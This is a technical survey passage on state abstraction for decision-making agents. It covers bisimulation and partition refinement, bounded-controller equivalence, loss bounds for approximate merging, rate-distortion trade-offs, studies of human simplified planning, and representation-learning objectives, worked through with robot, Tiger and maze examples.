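The standard algorithm starts with too few classes and splits them only when it has to:

1. Put states in the same class if they have the same reward for every action.
2. Pick a class C and calculate each state's chance of moving into C under each action.
3. If states in the same class have different chances, split that class into groups with equal chances.
4. Repeat with every class, including the new ones, until nothing splits.

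The algorithm never separates two bisimilar states. They start in the same class because their rewards are equal. As long as every current class is a union of bisimulation classes, the two states have equal chances of reaching each current class, so no split separates them. When the splitting stops, the partition is a bisimulation. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) notes that it is the coarsest stable partition.

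Suppose a robot moves through three positions, A, B and C, in a corridor whose walls are either blue or grey. Its only action is to go forward. From A it always reaches B. From B it reaches C with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at B. It never leaves C, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. The walls never change colour. Position and colour together give six states.

Now change one number. In a grey corridor, the chance of leaving B is only 0.4.

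| Step | Colour has no effect | Grey halves the chance of leaving B |
|---|---|---|
| Group by reward | {A, B}, {C} | {A, B}, {C} |
| Compare chances of reaching C | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A}, {B blue}, {B grey}, {C} |
| Compare chances of reaching each class at B | no change | {A blue}, {A grey}, {B blue}, {B grey}, {C} |

Refinement stops at three classes if colour has no effect and at five if it does. Colour makes no difference to what happens at A, where the robot always moves to B, but it determines which of the two B classes the robot reaches. If the corridor had ten positions before C and colour affected only what happens at the last one, the model would need 21 classes instead of 11.

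The extra split at A depends on the colour persisting. If someone repainted the walls at random after every step, the colour at A would be no evidence of the colour at B, and four classes would be enough.

The robot may need to know the colour at A to choose well. With a discount factor of 0.9, going forward from A is worth 7.90 in a blue corridor and 7.04 in a grey one. If A also has a side exit that gives a reward of 7.5 and ends the trip, the robot should go forward when the walls are blue and leave when they are grey. Without the exit, the robot has nothing to decide, and a designer who wanted to preserve only the best action could merge all six states.

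### The cost of refinement

Each round that changes the partition adds at least one class, so a model with |S| states needs at most |S| − 1 rounds, as *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives a running time of O(|M| log |S| + |M| log |Act|) if the algorithm chooses carefully which class to test next, where |M| is the size of the model and |Act| the number of actions. This is only slightly more than the time needed to read the model. The algorithm can also start from a finer partition, provided that this partition doesn't separate states that belong together. For instance, grouping states by their shortest path to the goal would have separated A from B at once.

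The list of states may be too long to write down. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach 2013, first published in 1997) avoids the list by describing each class with a logical formula, such as "at B and the walls are grey". The number of splits is then polynomial in the size of the final partition, and the order of the splits does not affect the result. But each split requires logical operations that are NP-hard in general.

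The final partition can also be exponentially larger than the description the designer started with. For example, suppose thirty features add rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on when present. Thirty numbers describe these rewards, yet no two combinations of features earn the same total, so the algorithm cannot merge any states. Tolerating small differences within a class helps, but Dean and colleagues show that there may then be several ways to split a class into equally few parts, and that an early choice among them can affect the size of the final partition.

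### What a limited controller can tell apart

Bisimulation separates two states if any series of actions would reveal a difference. In *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Anthony Nixon replaces "any series of actions" with a fixed family of controllers. Each controller has at most m internal states. Its internal state determines its action, or the probabilities of its actions, and each observation moves it to another internal state. In the main version, the controller runs for T steps and has a clock, so it can follow different rules at different steps.

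Two histories of equal length are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all remaining observations under every controller in the family. Merging equivalent histories produces a smaller model. Nixon proves that this model gives every controller in the family the same probabilities of observations as the original, that no other model built from histories does this with fewer classes, and that the model is unique apart from the names of the classes. The proof follows the one for automata, because adding the same observation to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent.

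For controllers with a clock, the merged model is also exact for any goal that depends only on what the agent sees and does. For example, a goal might reward the agent for seeing a green lamp and penalize it for each movement. Every controller has the same expected score in both models, so the best achievable score is also the same.

The choice of controller family affects which histories merge. Suppose an agent can tell two situations apart only by pressing one button and then a different one. A deterministic controller with one internal state and no clock always presses the same button, so it never finds the difference. A controller that picks a button at random each time sometimes finds it. Nixon uses a case like this to prove that, without a clock, random controllers can separate histories that deterministic controllers of the same size cannot. With a clock, random controllers lose this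 advantage, so a designer needs to test only deterministic ones.

### The exact experiments

Nixon computed the exact classes for the Tiger problem and for small grid worlds. The controllers in this table have one internal state. Those without a clock repeat a single action, and those with a clock follow a fixed series of actions.

| Problem | Steps | Histories | Classes without a clock | Classes with a clock |
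|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Tiger | 4 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Tiger | 10 | 2,047 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 3 | 85 | 22 | 22 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 2 | 21 | 6 | 6 |

The savings in the last column are trivial, even though they halve the number of histories. Over four steps, Tiger has 15 unfinished histories and 16 finished ones. Its 16 classes are the 15 unfinished histories, each on its own, and one class for all the finished ones. The counts in the other rows fit the same pattern. Merging finished histories achieves nothing because they have no future left to predict.

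An agent in the Tiger problem can normally merge the histories "left, right" and "right, left", because the two sounds cancel out. It can't here, because these histories record the sounds but not the actions. A controller with a clock may open a door at the first step and listen at the second, and then only the second sound is evidence about where the tiger is now. Without a clock, a controller that listens at all listens at every step, so only the number of left sounds matters, which gives 56 classes over ten steps. An agent that recorded its actions could have the clock and still merge many of these histories.

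In every exact test of a goal defined on observations and actions, the plan chosen with the merged model scored as well as the best plan for the original, as the theorem requires. However, merging did not save planning time. For Tiger over ten steps, planning took about 1.1 seconds with the original model and 1,200 seconds with the merged one.

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of controllers grows even faster with memory. In the 3 × 3 grid, 5 deterministic controllers without a clock have one internal state, and 6,405 have at most two. Allowing a third state would add more than 66 million. Nobody has yet proved that an exact method must take exponential time. For now, the theorem is more useful for defining what a limited agent could notice than for building its model.

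### Rewards the agent cannot see

When the reward depends on a hidden fact, Nixon offers a bound instead of an exact guarantee. The distance between two histories is the largest difference that any controller in the family could produce between their future observations. (In Tiger with one step left, "heard left" and "heard right" are 0.49 apart, because the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.745 after one and 0.255 after the other.) If the designer merges only histories within a distance ε of each other, the value of any controller changes by at most

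L × T × ε

where L limits how much the expected reward can differ for each unit of difference in future observations.

Tiger's rewards range from −100 to 10, and the paper sets L at 110. With two steps and ε = 0.5, "heard left" and "heard right" merge and the error bound is 110, while the measured error was 2.89. Listening twice is worth −2, and opening a door at random twice is worth −90. An error of 110 could reverse their order, so the bound doesn't help choose between them.

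For some controllers, no finite L satisfies the paper's definition, including 110. One example is a controller that listens once and then opens the right-hand door. Opening that door earns −6.5 on average if the tiger sounded as if it was on the left, and −83.5 if it sounded as if it was on the right. The sound after a door opens is random in both cases, so under this controller the two histories have the same distribution of future observations. The definition requires the difference in reward, 77, to be at most L times the difference between those distributions, which is zero.

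Exact merging caused no loss in tests of up to ten steps with Tiger's standard reward, but these tests were not demanding. The controllers could not respond to what they heard, so the best any of them could do in either the merged or the original model was to listen at every step.

Even exact merging can reduce an agent's reward. Suppose a robot reads a label that marks a crate as fragile or sturdy, with equal probability, and then must move it. Carrying the crate is worth 4. Sliding it is worth 6 if it is sturdy and −10 if it is fragile. Nobody opens the crate until the robot has gone, and nothing the robot sees after reading the label depends on the label. The two histories therefore give the same future observations under every controller, so they count as one state under the theorem. A robot that remembers the label can earn 5 on average, while a robot that has merged the two histories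 does best by always carrying the crate, which earns 4.

When the goal depends on more than what the agent sees and does, a controller may be able to exploit a difference that no controller can detect. The robot can exploit the label even though it will never see the consequences. The same problem arises with slow damage and with harm to people outside the range of the agent's sensors. The designer can fix this by including the reward among the observations when comparing histories, even if the agent will never observe it. This puts the two labels in separate classes, but it works only for consequences that the designer has thought to include.

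### Merging relative to skills

The partition also depends on how long each of the agent's actions lasts. A driver who plans one turn at a time has to keep track of which lane the car is in. A driver who plans in whole journeys can leave the lane to the skill of driving. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, extend bisimulation to skills, which are options that run for several steps before the agent chooses again. Two histories may share a class if:

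- the same skills are available after both;
- each skill earns the same expected reward while it runs;
- each skill has the same discounted probability of ending in each class.

The discounted probability weights an ending after τ steps by γ^τ, so a skill that takes longer to reach the same place counts as different.

There is again a unique coarsest partition, and an agent that plans with it can choose among its skills as well as one that uses the full history. Huang and colleagues also prove that joining skills end to end never requires a finer partition. The starting class determines the class in which the first skill is likely to end, and that second class determines what the next skill will do, so the starting class determines the likely result of the whole series. Longer skills may therefore allow a coarser partition.

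In the corridor with the slow grey B, suppose the robot has one skill, "go forward until you reach C", and receives a single reward on arrival. If the length of the trip does not matter, A and B lead to the same result in either colour, so the five classes merge into two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay affects the value of the reward, and all five classes are needed again.

The guarantee covers only choices between skills. An agent that commits to a long skill can't change its plan halfway through, so its best result may be worse than that of an agent that chooses at every step.

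Huang and colleagues tested the idea on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. They trained models with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps and limited how much information the planner's state could hold. With a loose limit, the robot reached its goal about equally often at every skill length. As they tightened the limit, the models with the shortest skills failed first.

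The longer skills also changed what the planner's state contained. With 20-step skills, a state of about 56 bits was enough to recover the robot's position with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect), while with 5-step skills a state of about 121 bits gave only 0.90. For the same number of bits, the state held less information about the robot's joints when the skills were longer. The theorem does not strictly cover this comparison, because the researchers trained each model separately and nothing forced the long skills to be combinations of the short ones.

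The planner can ignore the joints because the network that carries out each skill still receives the full observation at every step. The agent still distinguishes between postures when it moves its legs, but the model it uses to choose a route omits posture.

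## Cutting the model down to a fixed budget

Exact merging removes only distinctions that make no difference, so it can leave more than a billion classes, as in the example of the thirty features with different rewards. A robot with room for a thousand classes has to merge states whose differences matter, so its designer needs to know how much reward the robot could lose by merging them.

### How much loss a tolerance allows

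Abel and colleagues relax the exact criteria by adding a tolerance, ε. In their simplest version, two states may share a class if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent finds the best policy for the merged model and then follows it in the real environment. Its loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

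A shortened form of the proof has three steps:

1. Let Δ be the largest error in the merged model's action values. The model values an action by averaging, over the members of a class, the immediate reward plus γ times the model's value for the next class. Putting the true next values into this average would change it by at most γΔ. The result would be an average of the members' true action values, which is within ε of each of them. So Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ).
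2. The model may overrate the action it recommends by Δ and underrate the best action by Δ. The recommended action is therefore at most 2ε / (1 − γ) worse than the best one.
3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. Adding the discounted losses multiplies the figure by 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1 / (1 − γ).

The bound weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
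| Largest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Bound on the loss | 200ε | 20,000ε |
| Bound when ε = 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| Tolerance at which the bound becomes useless | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Tolerance that guarantees a loss of at most 1 per cent of the largest total | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

A loss bound of 200 is useless when the agent cannot earn more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent with γ = 0.99, the designer can merge only states whose action values differ by at most one two-millionth of their possible range.

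Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the bound becomes useless at ε = 0.025. In a taxi problem with 626 states, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of classes without losing value. Larger tolerances reduced the value steeply, because a taxi earns nothing if its model lacks something it needs to finish the trip. In a random problem with 100 states, exact merging removed no states, and the value declined smoothly as the tolerance grew. That problem had many nearly optimal policies, so the agent could lose the best one and still do well.

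A designer who does not know the optimal values can compare rewards and transitions instead. Suppose the members of a class have rewards within ε of each other, and their chances of moving into any given class are also within ε. Abel and colleagues' bound for this case had (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, but Abel later reported a mistake in the proof. Taïga and colleagues supplied a complete proof of a tighter bound in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018). For a model with K classes, the loss is at most

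(2ε + 2γ(K − 1)ε) / (1 − γ)²

*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) uses the same form. K appears because small errors in the chance of reaching each class can add up across classes. With 100 classes and γ = 0.9, the bound is 18,020ε, which is useless once ε reaches about 0.00055.

Abel and colleagues also consider merging states whose action values have the same proportions. The pairs (10, 5) and (8, 4) would match, since the first action has two thirds of the total in both. But the bound also depends on the difference between the totals, 15 and 12, so merging states that differ in scale loosens it.

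### Where the loss comes from

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, trace the error in a merged model's values to two causes. The model stores one value for states that have different values, and it makes those states share a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the lift is worth 10 and the stairs 4 in one state, while the lift is worth 4 and the stairs 10 in another. Both states are worth 10 with the best action, so storing one value for them causes no error. But if the states are equally common, either action is worth 7 on average, so the robot loses 3 by having to use the same rule in both.

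Guan and colleagues have the agent maximise its expected reward minus a penalty of λ for each class. Their program divides a map into squares and can split any square into four. It compares the best action value in the whole square with the best in any of the four parts, and splits the square if the difference is at least 3(1 − γ)λ. The threshold includes a factor of 3 because each split adds three classes. If the difference later falls below the threshold, the program merges the four parts again.

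On a maze with 256 cells, a penalty of 10 produced 34 classes and a penalty of 5 produced 55. The maze had two narrow corridors that offered shorter routes. The program used them when the penalty was 5 but took a longer path when it was 10.

The loss also depends on how the agent uses its classes. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, compares methods that use the same partition. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly to increase the total reward. They converge to policies whose average loss per step is at most ε, the largest difference in action values within a class. Approximate value iteration and approximate policy iteration fit a value function first, and their loss per step can grow in proportion to ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

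The two kinds of method can represent the same policies, so the difference comes from how they search. Fitting a value function reduces prediction errors, including errors that have little to do with the choice of action. Russo shows that policy iteration becomes equivalent to a policy gradient method if it weights errors by how often the agent visits each state and changes the policy gradually. The weighting alone is not enough. Russo's guarantee assumes that the agent starts from a wide enough range of states, and it does not account for errors from limited data or from stopping the search early.

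### Counting bits instead of classes

A tolerance limits the difference within a class but doesn't say which distinctions are worth their cost. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication, asks how small the loss can be for a given number of bits. The rate is the information that the stored value M carries about the original X:

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

H(M) is the uncertainty about M in bits, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty left once X is known. The distortion is what the compression loses, which for an agent can be reward.

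The lamp beside the lift is green with probability 0.76. An exact record of its colour carries 0.80 bits, less than one because green is more common than red. If the robot's memory flips the reading 10 per cent of the time, the stored value has an uncertainty of 0.87 bits. The random flips account for 0.47 of these, so the stored value carries 0.40 bits about the lamp. When the robot chooses its route, it treats the stored value as the lamp's actual colour.

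| What the robot stores | Bits per trip | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The exact reading, on every other trip | 0.40 | 6.88 |
| The reading, flipped 10 per cent of the time | 0.40 | 7.21 |
| The reading, with green flipped 5 per cent of the time and red 19 per cent | 0.40 | 7.24 |
| The exact reading | 0.80 | 7.76 |

Three of these rows use about the same number of bits but earn different rewards. Flipping both colours equally often gives 7.21, but flipping red more often than green does slightly better with the same number of bits. Returns also diminish, since the first 0.40 bits can raise the reward by 1.24 and the remaining 0.40 add only 0.52.

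A single reading occupies one binary memory cell whether it is exact or noisy, so these savings do not automatically reduce the memory the robot needs. To benefit from a rate of 0.40, the robot would have to compress many readings together or send them over a channel shared with other signals.

Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, apply the same trade-off to the choice of actions. Their agent starts with a default policy and pays for departing from it. It maximises

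F = V − D / β

where V is its expected reward and D measures how far its policy differs from the default. When β is close to zero, the agent copies the default. When β is very large, it behaves optimally. If the agent may also choose the default, and uses the same one in every state, the average cost becomes the number of bits that its actions carry about the state.

The agent can solve this problem with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between raising the probability of the better actions in each state and resetting the default to the average of the resulting policies. At low β, the agent acts in much the same way in many states, so it no longer needs to tell them apart. Larsson and colleagues demonstrate this on a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, where the agent can move between single cells and blocks of four. They add a penalty that rules out impossible moves, because a default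 shared by all states can assign probability to moves that are impossible in some of them.

### Adjusting the resolution while planning

The designer still has to decide how fine the model should be. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proposes that the agent start with a coarse model and refine it as planning proceeds. The method compresses actions as well as states, because the same movement can have different roles in different situations. For a walking robot, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and the left leg when the right one is.

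For each resolution, the method looks for abstract states S̄ and abstract actions Ā that minimise

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β × average distortion

The first term is the number of bits kept about the state, and the second is the number kept about the action once the abstract state is known. λ sets the weight of the action bits relative to the state bits. A larger β penalizes errors more heavily and so produces a finer model. The distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between their distributions of next states. Rosas measures that distance by the same standard, so the distortion includes differences that appear only several steps later.

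Rosas proves that the error in the agent's values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the current coarse problem, and the abstraction error comes from the coarseness of the model. If coarseness can cause an error of 2, reducing the learning error from 0.1 to 0.01 helps little. The agent therefore moves to a finer model once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

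The table gives the effective number of state-action pairs in each model as a share of the original number. For the adaptive method, it uses the first model that produced an optimal policy.

| Task | Original pairs | Exact merging of states | Exact merging of states and actions | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
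| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20.1% | 13.3% |

In Four Rooms, where the agent walks to one of four goals, most of the reduction came from states. The method kept 37 per cent of the effective number of states and 86 per cent of the actions. In Taxi it kept 67 per cent of the states but only 24 per cent of the actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter in few places. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key to open a door, it reduced both by almost two thirds.

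Another test used a ring of two to seven computers that failed more often when their neighbours were down. The agent could reboot one machine at a time. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the full information to earn 99 per cent of the reward it earned with the full model. The abstract states mostly reflected local patterns of failure, such as how many adjacent machines were down.

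These results show that small tasks contain a lot of detail an agent can do without, but they do not yet give a bounded agent a way to avoid handling it. The experiments assume a known model and calculate distortions on the full problem, which for Taxi involves about 4.5 million comparisons between pairs. The switching rule also uses average distortion, while the theorem requires worst-case distortion.

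### What a smaller model saves

A budget can cover at least four things: storing the model, learning it from data, planning with it, and finding out which distinctions to drop. Reducing the resources needed for one can leave those needed for another unchanged or increase them.

Storage includes the rule that assigns detailed states to classes. Even a model with only 55 classes needs a lot of storage if it has to list the class of each of a billion states. Guan and colleagues avoid such a list by using squares as classes, so the agent can find its class from its coordinates. The percentages that Rosas reports don't measure storage, because they give less weight to labels that the model rarely uses, and the solver could use as many labels as there were original pairs.

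Planning can take longer even with fewer classes, as it did after the exact merging of histories that a limited controller cannot tell apart. Learning can also be slower at first. On 16 × 16 grids, Guan and colleagues' program initially lagged behind an ordinary method that used every cell, because it had to discover a useful partition as well as a policy. When the goal moved and the program could reuse its old partition, it learned faster than all the other methods they tested, though some areas near the old goal remained more finely divided than necessary.

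The starting resolution had a similar effect. The program needed the fewest training episodes to reach a 95 per cent success rate when it began at an intermediate resolution. Beginning with a single class gave it too little information to learn quickly, and beginning with very small squares gave it too many cases to learn.

Working out what to drop often takes the most work. Abel asks that an abstraction be easy to create, make planning or learning faster, and preserve nearly optimal behaviour, and shows that any two of these are trivial to achieve without the third. Keeping every state takes no work and loses no reward, but it saves no time. Merging all states into one is equally easy and makes planning instant, but the resulting policy may be useless. Solving the full problem and then merging states with the same best action gives a small model and an optimal policy, but the agent has already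 done the work that the model was supposed to save.

In their experiments, Abel and colleagues solved each problem before merging its states. This is a fair way to measure how much compression is possible, but it saves effort only if the agent can reuse the result, for example on later tasks with similar structure. A designer should therefore compare the effort of finding an abstraction with the effort it saves over all the tasks the model will serve.

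### How people simplify

People also plan with limited memory and attention. Mark Ho and colleagues, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), tested whether people leave irrelevant obstacles out of their mental models when planning a route. Their theory, value-guided construal, holds that people represent only some of the obstacles, balancing the quality of the plan against the effort of representing each one. It predicts that they will represent obstacles that affect the choice of route, even those far from the best path, and leave out irrelevant ones, even those close to it.

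Participants found their way through mazes, and the researchers then tested their memory of the obstacles. The statistical model of the answers included the predictions of value-guided construal and ten alternatives based on other ways of searching for a route, the places people tend to visit, and simple visual cues. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more than removing any one of the alternatives.

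People might remember an obstacle because it stands out visually or because they had to walk around it. To check the first possibility, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 new participants who did not have to plan. To check the second, they had another 80 people follow a marked path that an earlier participant had taken. After the researchers accounted for both groups' answers, the theory still helped predict what the original participants remembered (χ² = 106.4 for accuracy and 18.6 for confidence, with one degree of freedom each).

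This is good evidence that planning affects which obstacles people remember, but weaker evidence about how they choose which ones to plan with. Ten obstacles have 1,024 possible subsets, and a person who compared a plan for each subset would do far more work than one who planned with all ten obstacles. People may instead use a shortcut that usually picks the same obstacles. Memory is also an indirect measure, because someone could consider an obstacle while planning and forget it afterwards.

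David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo studied a similar trade-off in causal explanations. Their *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) reports six studies with more than 2,000 participants in total. People generally preferred a causal model with fewer distinctions, unless the missing detail would help with a decision they expected to make. These studies asked people to judge models that the researchers had written, whereas the maze experiments infer a person's model from memory. The results therefore show which simplifications people approve of, but people may not construct the same ones themselves.

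### Rare features with large effects

A common objection to compression is that it preserves average performance, so it may discard a feature that rarely matters but is sometimes decisive. Suppose an alarm sounds on one trip in a thousand, and a robot that ignores it loses 100. The average loss is 0.1 per trip, compared with 1.76 for ignoring the lamp.

Whether the robot keeps the alarm depends on how the designer measures its budget. If the designer subtracts 0.5 units of reward for each extra class, the lamp is worth keeping and the alarm is not. If the designer subtracts 1 unit for each bit, both are worth keeping. The alarm carries only 0.011 bits per trip because it is nearly always silent, so it saves almost 9 units of reward per bit, while the lamp saves about 2.2. Rate-distortion methods therefore needn't drop rare features, and can even favour them, if the distortion measures lost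 reward. If it measures prediction errors instead, keeping the alarm would reduce it very little, since always predicting silence is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Limited data is also a problem. The alarm has a 37 per cent chance of never sounding in the robot's first thousand trips, and if it doesn't, a program that learns only from those trips has no reason to keep the alarm in its model.

Rosas proves that if the rarest state has weight w in the average, the worst loss from abstraction can be as large as the average loss divided by w. In the alarm example, the average loss is 0.1 and the rarest state has weight 0.001, so the limit is 100, which is exactly what the robot loses when it ignores the alarm. Giving all states equal weight doesn't remove the problem in a large model, because with 10,000 states the worst loss can still be 10,000 times the average.

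One remedy is to give rare situations more weight when choosing the classes. If alarms make up a tenth of the cases in that calculation, ignoring them adds 10 to the average loss instead of 0.1, so the program will keep alarms as a separate class even with a penalty of 0.5 per class. The robot should still use the true frequency when it plans, or it will behave as if alarms were common. The extra weight helps only if the designer knows which situations need it.

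Another remedy is to limit the worst loss instead of the average. This protects the alarm without requiring a choice of weight, but Rosas notes that the worst-case measure in the theorem often takes a great deal of computation. It can also force the model to keep distinctions in states the robot will never reach. Guan and colleagues recovered the narrow corridors by lowering the penalty for each class, but this makes the whole model larger to save a few details.

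When a danger is known, fixing the distinction in advance is simpler. The designer can reserve one class for "alarm sounding" and have the program compress everything else, or build a separate rule that stops the robot whenever the alarm sounds. If the robot can recover from a loss of 100 and makes thousands of trips, the average may be the right measure, and dropping the alarm distinction is correct when keeping it would lose more than 0.1 per trip. If the loss would destroy the robot or injure someone, later successes cannot make up for it, and the designer should not use the average to decide whether to keep the distinction.

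## Learning from experience what to keep

Most of the methods so far start from a causal graph, a list of states or known action values. A robot that learns from camera images usually has none of these. It has an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code. Training adjusts the encoder to improve a score called the training objective. The robot treats two images with the same code as one situation, so the choice of objective largely determines which distinctions it keeps.

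### Four kinds of information

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent's actions can change it and whether it affects the reward. Its example is someone who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change it | the curtain | a nearby bird, which the moving curtain scares away |
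| The agent cannot change it | the weather | a distant plane |

Opening the curtain is best in any weather, so the person can choose well while thinking only about the curtain. More generally, an agent can ignore an uncontrollable factor if the factor changes on its own, does not influence anything controllable, and contributes to the reward only as a separate added term. For example, if the robot earned 2 extra on warm days by either route, it could ignore the temperature. Wind fails this test for a sailor because it moves the boat. The lift's condition also fails, because a broken lift lowers the payoff of riding by 20 and leaves the payoff of the stairs unchanged.

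The table sorts features by their effects, not by their value as evidence. It puts the lamp in the same cell as the plane, but the robot's encoder still has to read the lamp, even if the code then stores only an estimate of whether the lift works.

Wang and colleagues' program learns a state with three parts. Part x holds what the agent needs for choosing, y changes independently of the agent, and z can depend on everything but affects only itself. The program minimises

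reconstruction error + α (KL_x + β KL_y + β KL_z)

Each KL term measures how much new information the observations add to the corresponding part (x, y or z). Setting β below 1 penalizes information in x more than information in y or z, so optimization moves as much information as possible out of x. The agent then acts on x alone, which simplifies its choices, but the model must still reconstruct the full observations during training.

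An earlier method, TIA, from *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), builds each image from a signal picture and a noise picture. A shaking camera moves both, and in tests by Wang and colleagues TIA failed to ignore the camera's movements. In their own method, if one hidden process drives both the signal and the noise, all three end up in x. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the performance of Wang and colleagues' method with distractions as moderate and more variable.

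### What each training objective keeps

Four objectives are common. In the formulas, o is an observation, a an action, r a reward and z the code, and p̂ and Q̂ are the network's predictions of probabilities and action values. The program minimises the average over all steps of one of these losses:

- Reconstruct the observation: −log p̂(o_t | z_t)
- Predict the action: −log p̂(a_t | z_t, z_{t+1})
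- Match rewards and transitions: −log p̂(r_t | z_t, a_t) − log p̂(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)
- Match values: (Q̂(z_t, a_t) − r_t − γ max Q̂(z_{t+1}, a))², with the maximum over next actions a

| Objective | Controllable, affects reward | Uncontrollable, affects reward | Controllable, no effect on reward | Uncontrollable, no effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the observation | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
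| Predict the action | keeps what reveals the action | can drop | keeps what reveals the action | can drop |
| Match rewards and transitions | keeps | keeps | can drop | can drop |
| Match values | keeps if it changes a value | keeps if it changes a value | can drop | can drop |

A model trained by reconstruction keeps everything only if its code has enough capacity. In an image of 84 × 84 pixels, a lamp that covers 16 pixels makes up 0.2 per cent of the picture. If the code can hold either the lamp or a video playing behind it, but not both, storing the video reduces the loss far more. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* reports an experiment with models of three sizes that learned to make a simulated cheetah run. Even the smallest had enough capacity when the background was plain, but irrelevant features took up most of the capacity when it was complex.

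A model trained only to predict the next value of its own code can discard every distinction, because a code that never changes is perfectly predictable. Training it to predict rewards also prevents this, but only once the data contain different rewards. If a robot has never reached its goal and every reward so far is zero, a constant code still gets a perfect score.

Matching rewards without transitions fails in a different way. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that in cart-pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the total future reward also requires both velocities. The transition term preserves the velocities because the current position and angle do not determine the next ones.

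A program that fits a single value to each state can merge a charger three steps to the left with one three steps to the right, and then the robot doesn't know which way to turn. The loss above avoids this by fitting a value to each action. It can still drop details that matter only after a change of options, such as whether the stairs beyond the lobby are wet. (Value equivalence applies the same idea to whole models.)

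### Which objectives are enough for control

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, study idealised objectives in which the program maximises information, measured in bits:

- Forward: I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), what the current code and action reveal about the next code
- State-only: I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t), the same without the action
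- Inverse: I(A_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t), what the next code reveals about the action, given the current code

In this analysis, an objective is sufficient if every code that maximises it preserves the optimal action values. The analysis assumes the agent observes the full state, the data cover all states, and the program maximises the objective perfectly. An objective that is insufficient under these conditions is not guaranteed to preserve those values under worse ones.

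Rakelly and colleagues prove that the forward objective is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. A code that is maximally informative about future codes is also maximally informative about future rewards, so seeing the full state would not change the expected total reward. This code can discard noise that is independent at each step, but it keeps anything predictable, including a background video irrelevant to the task.

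The state-only objective is not sufficient. Suppose two rooms each have two doors, one to a room with a reward and one to a room without. The left door leads to the reward from one room, and the right door does from the other. An agent that picks doors at random reaches the reward half the time from either room, so a code that merges the two rooms maximises the objective on that agent's data. But an agent that plans with the merged code must choose the same door in both rooms. In Rakelly and colleagues' version, it earns 0.5 instead of 1.

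A code trained with the inverse objective can omit the colour of a traffic light, because a car's successive positions already reveal whether the driver braked or accelerated. Training the code to predict the current reward as well doesn't solve the problem. The reward may be zero on both red and green while the car waits at the line, and the penalty for running a red light comes only after the car has crossed.

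Good driving in the training data can make the problem worse. Suppose half the lights are red and the driver nearly always obeys them. If the code contains only the car's position, the action has one bit of uncertainty, which the next position resolves, so the score is about 1 bit. If the code also contains the light, the action is almost certain and the next code adds almost no information about it, so the score is close to 0. The objective therefore favours the code that leaves out the light.

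### Learning causes from several environments

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues show that the reward's causal ancestors (its direct causes, their causes and so on) are enough for a model that preserves rewards and transitions. To find them without a causal graph, they compare environments that share the same mechanisms but differ in other ways. A set of features is a candidate if the same predictor based on those features works best in every environment. A wall colour that goes with working lifts in one building and broken lifts in another fails this test. With data from only one building, the program may be unable to tell a coincidence from a cause.

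The method assumes that each observation identifies the underlying state, and it could reject useful evidence when that assumption fails. Suppose the lift works 80 per cent of the time in one building and 50 per cent in another, while the lamps are equally accurate. A green lamp means a 94.7 per cent chance that the lift works in the first building and 81.8 per cent in the second, so no single predictor based on the lamp is best in both. Yet in both buildings the robot should take the lift when the lamp is green and the stairs when it is red.

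### Experiments with distracting backgrounds

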